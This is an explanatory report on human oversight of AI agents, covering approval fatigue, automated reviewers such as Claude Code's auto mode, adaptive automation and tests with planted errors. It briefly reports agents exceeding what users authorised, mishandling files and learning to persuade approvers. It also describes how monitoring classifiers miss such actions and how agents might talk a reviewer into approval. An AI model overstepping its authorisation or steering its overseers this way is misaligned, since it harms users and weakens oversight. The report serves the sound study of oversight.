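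Participants were free to use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. In ordinary work they would probably rely more on the display, which could help or hurt them.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants in the study of the three shorter displays who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." The agent had usually gone to a sensible website, looked for the right information and done the right calculation, but had misread a page or stopped too early.

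A sensible-looking process is weak evidence because wrong answers have one too. Suppose that one answer in five is wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is wrong is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

It has fallen only from 20% to 17%. A user who feels reassured by the trace has usually learned much less than she thinks.

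The trace for row 31 would look reasonable too, and an accountant might well have taken the same steps. It wouldn't show that the agent had never read the email about the missing goods, because a trace lists only the actions the agent took.

Listing assumptions could help with this. If the agent wrote "Assumed that the full order arrived", she would know what to check. Participants liked the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. But the specification also showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. They also prepared the display by hand, and an automated version could add more mistakes.

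Making the plan together doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Half the tasks started with a flawed plan.

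Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and execution errors, so it could improve the results. But it didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent. He et al. think plausible plans misled them. Involvement also demanded more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws would probably be harder to see.

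Confidence fell in this experiment and rose with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display, but people got no better at telling right from wrong in either case. Confidence seems to depend on how much work the interface requires and how tidy it looks, so designers can't treat it as a sign that people are catching errors.

### How developers check in practice

Professional developers have had more time than most people to work out how to oversee agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in the summer of 2025, 12 from a single company. The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned with it and reviewed its work afterwards, but rarely watched it work. To keep the reviewing manageable, they used four shortcuts: they trusted the agent's plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed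 summaries and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying shortcut, because users then check less where they are least likely to spot an error by chance. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and "they looked legit," but he was mostly checking whether the code looked plausible.

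Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A developer who asks an agent to fix one problem may have to review everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts. The shortcuts also differ in reliability. The quality of tests depends on who wrote them, and one developer argued that humans should take full responsibility for the tests and then ignore the code. A plan doesn't offer the same protection, because the agent can depart from it. The interviews rely on people's own accounts, so they can't show how many errors each shortcut let through.

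An accountant has fewer of the better shortcuts. She could have the software check that every payment matches its order, but the payment for row 31 passes that test. Comparing payments with delivery notes would catch it.

### Approval fatigue

Each approval prompt covers a single action that the user can still prevent, which seems to avoid the problem of long traces, but an agent can produce hundreds of prompts in a session. For most of its history, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software developers, asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

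Its users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to that article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read those more carefully. But plans are also more a matter of taste, so even someone who reads everything equally well would find more to reject in them.

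Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, a seeded error meant to test whether the person overseeing the agent would catch it. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. People caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue.

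The testers had less to lose than a real developer because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a product decision. Even so, a real user would have to be several times more careful than the testers to catch most of the dangerous commands when prompted.

Reports of real incidents support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, typically to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed, so reading it more carefully would not have helped much. For example, a prompt might show a command that runs a script without showing that the script deletes a folder.

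*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, warns that repeatedly approving the same kind of action may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, even though it can look like growing trust in the agent.

### Less oversight or a different kind?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

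One reading is that oversight is eroding because people tire of prompts, switch them off, and then see only what happens to catch their eye. This fits the research on complacency, and the rise in interruptions doesn't rule it out. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she corrected the agent less often overall.

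Anthropic prefers another reading, that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them, and step in when it matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person whose approval the process needs before it can continue from one who stands outside the process and can change its course. They argue that routine approval provides no oversight. This is a good argument for Anthropic's reading, because if new users were approving routinely, they gave up little oversight when they stopped.

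But people also interrupt for reasons other than to correct Claude. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause, at 32%, was the user wanting to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Nobody counted Claude's mistakes, so we can't tell from the 9% what share of them people caught.

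The length of a turn also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a developer who waits for the result and then checks it may lose very little by not watching. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch an agent for that long.

Each reading could easily be true of some users. The data also compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The monitoring reading is less reassuring for the accountant than for developers, because a crash gives a developer a reason to interrupt, but nothing about row 31 would prompt the accountant to stop the agent.

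### Fewer prompts with better information

The most direct remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. An agent that matched that average and asked only before irreversible actions would show the user four prompts for every 500 actions. An agent that pays invoices would need to ask more often, but still far less than once per action.

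Half of the 12 users in a study of Magentic-UI saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Some also objected to having to approve changes to the plan that they had requested themselves. Two, however, preferred more prompts than strictly necessary so they wouldn't miss an important decision.

The drawback is that errors in all the other actions go through without the agent asking. The threshold for asking determines how many errors get through, and it is difficult to set when actions are judged one at a time. Changing an amount is reversible and paying an approved invoice is routine, but together they send £630 to the wrong place. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes prompts that link an action to what the agent has already done and show their combined consequences.

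For row 31, such a prompt could read "Pay £4,810. The supplier billed £4,180. The agent raised the amount to match the order and has not checked the delivery." An accountant who reads this has a real chance of stopping the mistake, which she wouldn't have if the prompt read only "Pay £4,810". The longer prompt takes more time to read, so it is practical only if she sees a few a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user could recover from an action, so that she can check more carefully when she couldn't.

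Designers can reduce prompts further by letting users approve a whole plan or write rules that allow certain actions in advance. But users can approve a bad plan because it looks plausible, as He and colleagues found, and rules can become too broad. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A rule that suits one task may also be wrong for a later one, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

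### Automated reviewers

Alternatively, a second AI system can decide which actions go ahead. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for most individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026. It allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder without further review. A classifier, which is a language model, decides whether to allow or block all other actions. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at length only about actions that look suspicious.

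The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. This precaution is sensible because a reasonable-sounding process readily persuaded the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study.

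When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user starts seeing prompts again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses a similar design. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that the user is interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. They don't report how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions.

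In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5%. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed errors in return for far fewer false alarms. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

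In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers had approved. It let 116 through, and testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%, so a tired human reviewer adds very little as a second check after auto mode. A person who sees only a handful of prompts might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

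Comparisons from real use are less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

These reviewers look for actions that are destructive, expose private data or exceed what the user authorised. The accountant authorised her agent to correct typing errors and prepare payments, and £4,810 matches the order. A reviewer built like Anthropic's would have little reason to object, particularly as it doesn't see the documents the agent read. It can take over much of the user's work of checking for security problems, but she still has to check the accounting herself.

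That division could still help her if she uses the attention it saves to check the figures. But she may take the silence to mean that someone has already checked them. She also sees less of what the agent is doing, which probably makes it harder to step in when the reviewer fails. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

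### Making the user think first

Reducing the number of prompts or adding an automated reviewer doesn't make the accountant think harder about the questions that still reach her. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to reason about it before they can accept an answer.

The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that identified this ingredient correctly three times in four. In the ordinary versions, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click to request it, depending on the version. The results below are for identifying the right ingredient.

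| | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. Even with forcing, people did much worse on those questions than people with no AI, and they followed the bad advice nearly half the time. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. It is therefore most useful when a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good, as with payments.

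Forcing also takes time and loses goodwill, and people rated the forcing versions as more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily pick the less safe one. Buçinca and colleagues also found signs that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't. Both groups became better at spotting the ingredient to remove, but only those who enjoy demanding thought became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

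Participants in the experiment received separate pieces of advice, with no agent working in the background and no other job to do. A busy accountant might answer a forcing question as automatically as she clicks "approve", so the agent should ask such questions rarely. If it proposes changing three amounts in a sheet of forty invoices and each question takes her a minute, asking about only those changes takes three minutes, while asking about all forty invoices takes so long that she might as well do the work herself.

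The wording of the question also affects which document she checks. If the agent asks "Is £4,810 correct?", it gives her its answer and she checks that against the order, which shows the same figure. If it asks "How much of this order arrived?", she has to look at the delivery note.

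## Moving work between person and agent during the task

When the agent asks the accountant how much of an order arrived, it hands one small part of its job back to her. It could also hand back the whole row, or every invoice from one supplier, and continue with the rest of the sheet. People tend to stop watching a machine that does the same part of a job for hours, so moving work back and forth might keep her attentive.

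Automation is adaptive if the system changes the division of work during the task, and adaptable if the person does. For example, an adaptive agent might return a supplier's invoices to the accountant because she hasn't opened a delivery note all afternoon. An adaptable agent might have a switch that she can move from "edit" to "suggest".

### What changes, and what triggers the change

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classified adaptive systems by what they change and what triggers the change. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, summarise the framework's four kinds of change: who does a task, when the task happens, how the system interacts with the person, and what information it shows. The invoice agent could give row 31 to the accountant, postpone it until she finishes her current supplier, ask her about it instead of leaving a comment,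 or open the delivery note beside it.

Which stage of the work moves also matters. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulated air traffic control experiment in which adaptive automation helped students more when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This result favours an agent that keeps opening documents and preparing payments but hands the decision about which amount is right back to the accountant.

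Several things could trigger a change:

| Trigger | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | An invoice and its order disagree | It ignores how busy or attentive she is |
| Her measured performance | She has approved two changes that later proved wrong | Somebody has to discover the errors, and by then she has missed them |
| A model of the person | Most people check less after 40 minutes, so the agent returns some rows then | The model may be wrong about her |
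| A physiological signal | A heart or brain sensor suggests that she is overloaded | Readings change quickly, and talking or emotion can affect them |
| A fixed schedule | She does every tenth invoice herself | Her turn may come at a bad moment |
| Her own command | She takes over a supplier | She has to realise that she needs to |

O'Hara and Higgins count a change as adaptive even when the person commands it, which other researchers would call adaptable. They exclude changes made on a fixed schedule, because nothing in the situation triggers them.

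Physiological triggers have some experimental support. In a 2003 study that O'Hara and Higgins review, students did a tracking task and received automated help when their brain activity indicated a rising workload. A "yoked" group received help on the same schedule, regardless of their own brain activity. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, which suggests that the timing of the help mattered and not just the amount. Office workers are unlikely to wear electrodes, but a yoked group is a good way to test any claim that an agent has learned when to involve its user.

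Measured performance is hard to use as a trigger in an office. A flight simulator immediately detects a missed malfunction, but nobody knows that £4,810 is wrong until somebody checks the delivery. In *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive and adaptable automation, triggers based on the person's state gave the strongest gains, and triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent ones. Johnson suggests that people may resent or worry about a system that takes over when they falter.

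### Who should decide

With adaptable automation, the user changes the division of work herself, so she knows when it has changed. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which students supervised several simulated autonomous vehicles, and the automation changed either at their command or when their performance changed. The students performed better and felt more confident when they commanded the changes, though their workload was higher.

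The people who most need work reassigned may not ask for it. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects several US Navy-funded experiments, including one in which people doing a simulated flight task could choose to automate part of it. Early on, those who managed their fuel worst used the automation most, but later, when participants were tired, those who managed their fuel worst rarely used it.

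Complacency makes this problem worse. A tired person may notice that she is tired, but someone who checks too little usually thinks she is checking enough, so she sees no reason to take work back. An adaptable agent would therefore not change how the accountant works in week four.

Another experiment in Morrison's collection compared letting people hand a task to the computer with having the computer take it. Participants did three flight tasks in four 20-minute sessions. In two sessions, they could hand the tracking task to the computer for two minutes at a time. In the other two, the computer took it at moments another participant had chosen, so the number and timing of changes were similar in both arrangements. Preliminary results showed that both arrangements slightly reduced performance, but the reduction was smaller when people decided for themselves.

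A system can also combine the two methods. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a control system for a simulated robot arm. The system changed the division of work automatically but let the operator override it. O'Hara and Higgins, apparently describing the same experiment, report that this combination generally improved performance and lowered workload compared with a fixed division or either method alone. Participants still preferred changes they had commanded to changes triggered by their performance, because they felt more in control and unexpected changes sometimes confused them.

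Having a choice doesn't always improve people's judgement, though. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that operators who chose how much information a system gave about itself used its advice no more accurately than operators with a fixed setting.

For oversight, whether work moves to the agent or to the person probably matters more than who starts the move. If the agent returns a row unnecessarily, the accountant loses a few minutes. If it takes on more work without asking, she may not notice, and that work may go unchecked. A sensible rule would let the agent return work on its own initiative and let her take work back at any time, but require her agreement before the agent takes on more.

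Under this rule, an overloaded user may fail to hand over work that she should, as the tired participants in Morrison's collection illustrate. That could be dangerous in a cockpit, because the aircraft keeps flying, but most invoices can wait until morning. The user could also agree in advance on when the agent should take on more work, much as the puzzle players in Luo and colleagues' experiment set their own idle time.

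### Whether manual work restores attention

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short return to manual work makes people better at catching a machine's failures afterwards. As in the 1993 complacency experiments, participants did two flight tasks by hand and had to catch malfunctions that the software monitoring the gauges missed.

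After 40 minutes, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then gave them back to the software. A second group did the same only if they had caught fewer than 57% of the malfunctions by then. A control group left the gauges to the software throughout. According to an early account in Morrison's collection, the first two groups caught about 60% of the malfunctions in the first ten minutes after the software resumed, compared with roughly 30% for the control group.

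The difference shrank over the rest of the experiment. According to another summary in the collection, detection declined at essentially the same rate after the manual period as before it. Manual work therefore seems to have restored people's attention without making it last longer. The experiment doesn't show why manual work helped, because no group had a rest or a different task instead. Participants might have relearned what a malfunction looked like or just benefited from a change.

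Later attempts were less successful. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007) compared 27 students who had repeated five-minute periods of manual control with 27 who had none. The first group caught more malfunctions and responded faster during the manual periods, but the improvement did not last once monitoring of the gauges was automated again. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) tested 60 people on old and new versions of the same simulation and found no significant effect of a manual period halfway through.

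Neither study repeated the 1996 experiment exactly. Jones's manual periods were half as long, and each combination of group and software reliability had only nine people. But Mustapha Mouloua co-wrote both the original paper and the 2013 paper and supervised Jones's dissertation, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the weaker results.

Johnson's meta-analysis found a modest benefit for safety and the handling of failures, with a Hedges' g of about 0.30 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.55). This average combines responses to failures with measures of situation awareness and covers many kinds of adaptive automation, most more elaborate than a manual break. The result makes some benefit from a manual break plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the effect lasts.

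There is stronger evidence that people catch errors in work they are doing than that they stay alert afterwards. A designer should therefore return to the user the rows where an error would matter, rather than give her easy rows to keep her alert and hope she then checks the difficult ones properly.

Regular manual work might also preserve skill, but hardly anyone has tested this. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured long-term retention. In two of them, people did the task manually afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive support and those who had used static support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support. Even so, O'Hara and Higgins report that NuScale, a designer of small nuclear reactors, intended its operators to do normally automated tasks by hand from time to time.

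### How much to move, and how often

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, compared the effects of how much of a task is automated and how long the automation runs. People worked on a main task while watching a gauge. Low, intermediate or high automation took over part of the main task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and people worked manually for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which seems to describe the same experiment, mentions 30 participants.

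The level of automation affected main-task performance and situation awareness more than the share of time under automation did. People performed best with low automation and were most aware with intermediate automation, although that awareness didn't improve their performance. The share of time under automation mainly affected how hard the main task felt and how well people watched the gauge. They watched the gauge better when the main task was automated for more of the time.

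This result is evidence against returning too much work to the accountant, because reconciling more of the agent's rows leaves her less attention for her own. However, the gauge was a separate task, so performance on it doesn't measure how well people catch the automation's errors. The best level and the best share of time also didn't make the best combination, so a designer can't choose them separately and assume they will work well together.

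Frequent switching can itself hurt performance. In the experiment in Morrison's collection that let people automate the tracking task, they did so between three and ten times per 20-minute session, and performance was worse in sessions with more switches. Struggling participants may have switched more, so switching may not have caused all of the decline. O'Hara and Higgins describe two other studies with similar results. In one, switching in either direction disrupted students playing Tetris, although moving to automation still helped in the hardest version of the game. In the other, a simulated reconnaissance mission, switching hurt performance when people were already very busy.

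An agent with a single threshold can switch too often. Suppose it offers to take more rows when the accountant has more than ten unreviewed changes, and returns them when she has ten or fewer. If she reviews changes about as fast as they arrive, the count could hover around ten and the rows could keep moving back and forth. Two thresholds with a gap between them would prevent this. For example, the agent could offer to take rows when she has more than 15 unreviewed changes and return them when she has fewer than five. O'Hara and Higgins also cite a suggestion to wait briefly before switching, in case the condition passes by itself.

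### Handing over a task in progress

Someone who takes over a task first has to rebuild situation awareness, which is why Bainbridge's process operators came in before their shifts started. When the agent adds row 31 to the accountant's list, she becomes responsible for it immediately, but she still has to find the documents.

Studies of automated driving usually measure take-over time, the time from the car's request until the driver responds, such as by holding the wheel, steering or braking. Researchers may also examine how well the person drives afterwards, because a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. The drivers in Victor's test-track study who crashed while looking at the obstacle could have responded almost instantly if they had understood that they needed to.

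A handover works only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose the payment for row 31 leaves in ten minutes. The accountant takes four minutes to see the notice, five to find the delivery note and the email about the missing goods, and two to correct the payment, so she finishes a minute too late. If the agent has already opened the delivery documents beside the invoice, that second step might take two minutes instead of five, and she would finish with two minutes to spare. Measuring only the time to her first click would miss most of this difference.

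Unlike an automated car, a spreadsheet agent can usually stop and wait. If nobody responds, it should hold the payment and not resume work on the row just because the accountant has been quiet.

At the moment of handover, the agent should state that the row is now hers, why it has stopped, what it has and hasn't done, what it assumed, and when a decision is due. For row 31 it could display:

"Row 31 is now yours. The invoice is for £4,180, but the order is for £4,810. I haven't checked the delivery, changed any amounts or prepared a payment. The payment run closes Friday at 4 p.m."

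The message leaves out the agent's guess that two digits were swapped, which can appear after she has entered her own answer.

The message should also appear in the row itself. One summary in Morrison's collection reports that people handled a return to manual control better when they could act directly on the objects in a display than when the interface was more complex, so a notice beside the figures would probably serve the accountant better than one in a separate chat window.

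### Predicting when the user will step in

An agent could learn when its user tends to intervene and ask her at those moments, instead of following a schedule. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from CowCorpus, recordings of 20 people each doing 20 tasks on real websites with an AI agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as searching for a return flight from Phoenix to Miami, and each participant chose the other ten.

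The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6 on the standard tasks, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on tasks people had chosen. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent out of a loop, or to operate menus that it couldn't handle. They also stepped in over preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, because some realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent choose something else.

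Guo and colleagues identified four styles by measuring how often and how late in the task each person intervened, how many steps they took, and whether they gave control back.

| Style | When people stepped in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Alternated with the agent |
| Hands-off | Rarely | Let the agent do most tasks from start to finish |
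| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently gave control back |

The styles are easy to recognise, but the grouping method always produces as many groups as the researchers ask for. The study also had only 20 people, so the four styles are best seen as a convenient description.

The researchers then trained models to estimate, at each action,

P(user steps in | current page, proposed action, steps so far)

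The model chose between asking the user and continuing. Users had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts below follow from the rates Guo and colleagues report.

| Method | Times it asked | Interventions it predicted, out of 37 | Correct on all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 16 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without this training | 67 | 12 | 68.1% |
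| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 64.1% |
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 14.7% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained versions of the same open models. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, but an agent that never asks also scores 85.3%. The trained model predicted eight interventions correctly, asked eight unnecessary questions, and missed 29 interventions.

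Accuracy is a poor guide here because it treats an unnecessary question and a missed intervention as equally bad. Suppose each question costs c, each missed intervention costs L, and a question at the right moment prevents the whole loss. Gemma then costs 16c + 29L, and Gemini costs 95c + 16L, so Gemini is better once L is more than about six times c. If a question costs £1 and an error costs £630, Gemini is far better, as long as the user still reads the questions after seeing so many. These models are all old now, and newer ones may predict interventions better.

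Guo and colleagues also put the trained models into a browser extension that asked the user only when the models predicted the user would step in. Sixteen people rated it on six questionnaire items, and their average score was 36.8% higher than the one the original participants gave the earlier agent. The researchers present this as a rise in usefulness and attribute it entirely to the predictions, because the underlying agent hadn't changed.

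That conclusion is too strong. Only four of the 16 participants had taken part before, and the study did not randomly assign people to the two agents. Participants answered questions about things such as effort, speed and the feeling of control, but the study did not count the errors they missed. They may also have liked the new agent simply because it interrupted them less. A yoked comparison, with an agent that asked equally often but at moments taken from another user's session, would show whether the predictions helped.

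A more basic problem for oversight is that the model learns when users do intervene, which may differ from when they should. The following example is an inference from how the training works, and Guo and colleagues did not test it. Suppose 10% of the agent's changes to a certain kind of invoice are wrong, and the accountant steps in only when she notices an error. She intervenes in 8% of cases if she notices 80% of the errors, but in only 3% if she notices 30%. An agent that asks whenever the predicted chance of intervention is above 5% would ask the attentive accountant about these invoices but not the complacent one, although it makes errors at the same rate for both.

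If the developer keeps retraining the model on her behaviour, her inattention could make the agent ask less, which gives her even less reason to check on it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for training on approvals, in which the agent learns to be persuasive rather than silent.

Guo and colleagues left the hands-off users out of both training and testing because their data contained no interventions to predict. That is reasonable for a study of prediction, but it excludes the people whose oversight is most in doubt. A model trained only on hands-off users would learn never to request user input. Some of these users may have had good reason to trust the agent on simple web searches, but their recorded behaviour doesn't show whether they had such a reason or were just not paying attention.

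A safer model would predict whether an action is likely to be wrong from errors confirmed later, without using the user's habits. Her habits could inform a separate decision about how to get her attention. *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations* (Natarajan, 2025) outlines thesis research on agents that model how much people rely on them and use this to decide when to act. Such an agent could hand more work back to its user when she relies on it too heavily, whereas an agent using the intervention model would probably stop requesting her input.

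### A schedule for the invoice sheet

The accountant's 40 invoices come from 20 suppliers, two from each. Suppose she needs three minutes to reconcile an invoice by hand and half a minute to review one the agent has done. Reconciling all 40 herself would take two hours, and reviewing the agent's work on them would take 20 minutes.

She could get rows back in two ways, by event and by rotation. The event is a disagreement between the invoice and the order, so she does every row where that happens, which is three rows in this sheet, including row 31. The rotation is by supplier, so she also does all the invoices from two other suppliers, and the agent chooses a different pair each time.

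| Rows | Number | Who reconciles them | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and order disagree | 3 | The accountant | 9 minutes |
| Two suppliers in rotation | 4 | The accountant | 12 minutes |
| All others | 33 | The agent, with her review | 16.5 minutes |
| Total | 40 | | 37.5 minutes |

The schedule takes 17.5 minutes longer than reviewing everything, but still more than 80 minutes less than doing the sheet by hand. At £1 a minute, it breaks even if it prevents one £630 error in every 36 sheets.

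The rows that disagree are the better use of her time, because they are the most likely to cause an overpayment. The rotation can catch errors that the first rule misses. If a supplier bills for a full order but delivers only part of it, the invoice and the order agree, so the first rule doesn't return that row to her. The rotation covers four of the 37 remaining rows, which gives her only about a one-in-nine chance of finding such an error. But finding one would show her that the agent doesn't check deliveries, and she could then have it return every row without a matching delivery note.

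The rotation also keeps her knowledge of the suppliers more current. She gets each supplier once every ten sheets, or about every ten weeks if she does one sheet a week. That may not be often enough for a supplier that often ships short, so she could have the agent return that supplier to her more frequently.

The agent should return the seven rows in two batches to limit switching. She could do one at the start and the other just before she approves the payments, when any short-lived improvement in her attention would help most. The agent should hide its answers to these rows until she has entered hers, then show any disagreements.

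On a busy day she can postpone work on the suppliers in the rotation. The rows that don't match remain her responsibility, and the agent holds their payments until she has dealt with them.

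## Testing whether the user still catches errors

A schedule like this may keep the accountant alert, or it may only use up 17.5 minutes of her time per sheet. To find out, a tester can plant errors in the agent's work and count how many she catches before the money is sent. A careless test can easily make her oversight look much better or worse than it is.

### Building the test

The tester first has to choose errors that matter. A user may sensibly save time by ignoring a misspelt supplier name, which costs nothing, but overpaying an invoice, paying it twice or paying the wrong bank account loses money. The agent's past mistakes are probably the best source of test errors. Small, plausible errors are more realistic than absurd ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of students who received AI-written code with planted bugs, most of the bugs were small local changes that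 left the code nearly right.

Each error has to pass the ordinary checks. If £4,810 stopped a total from balancing, the spreadsheet would flag it, and the test would measure the spreadsheet instead of the accountant. But she must also have a fair chance of finding the error, so she has to be able to open the delivery note or the email about the missing goods. Before the test, the tester can tell a colleague which row is wrong and ask for proof from the documents. If the colleague can't find any, the accountant couldn't either.

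Most of the sheet should be correct, because otherwise a user who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the correct changes should look suspicious, such as the agent's fix for a real typing error. The agent should make all of its changes as it does in normal use, unprompted and while the user is busy with other rows.

The test also needs a comparison, because an accountant who catches half the errors with the agent might have caught nine in ten without it, or only four in ten. Having people reconcile similar sheets alone shows how sharing the task affects the number of errors they catch. Testing the same person in her first week with the agent and again a month later shows whether her checking declines. Either way, the tester needs two sets of errors of similar difficulty, and half the people should get each set first. The comparison with working alone should also count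 the mistakes people make themselves, because a shared sheet with two wrong payments left in it may still be better than one where an accountant working alone made three.

Finally, the tester should score noticing, judging and correcting separately:

| Ability | What counts as success in row 31 |
|---|---|
| Noticing | She looks at the changed amount before the payment leaves |
| Judging | She says that £4,810 is wrong because part of the delivery was missing |
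| Correcting | She restores £4,180, and the firm pays that amount |

A user who objects to row 31 because she dislikes the colour of the cell has noticed the change but hasn't judged whether it is correct. A user who restores the figure after the payment has gone out has noticed the change and judged it correctly, but has acted too late.

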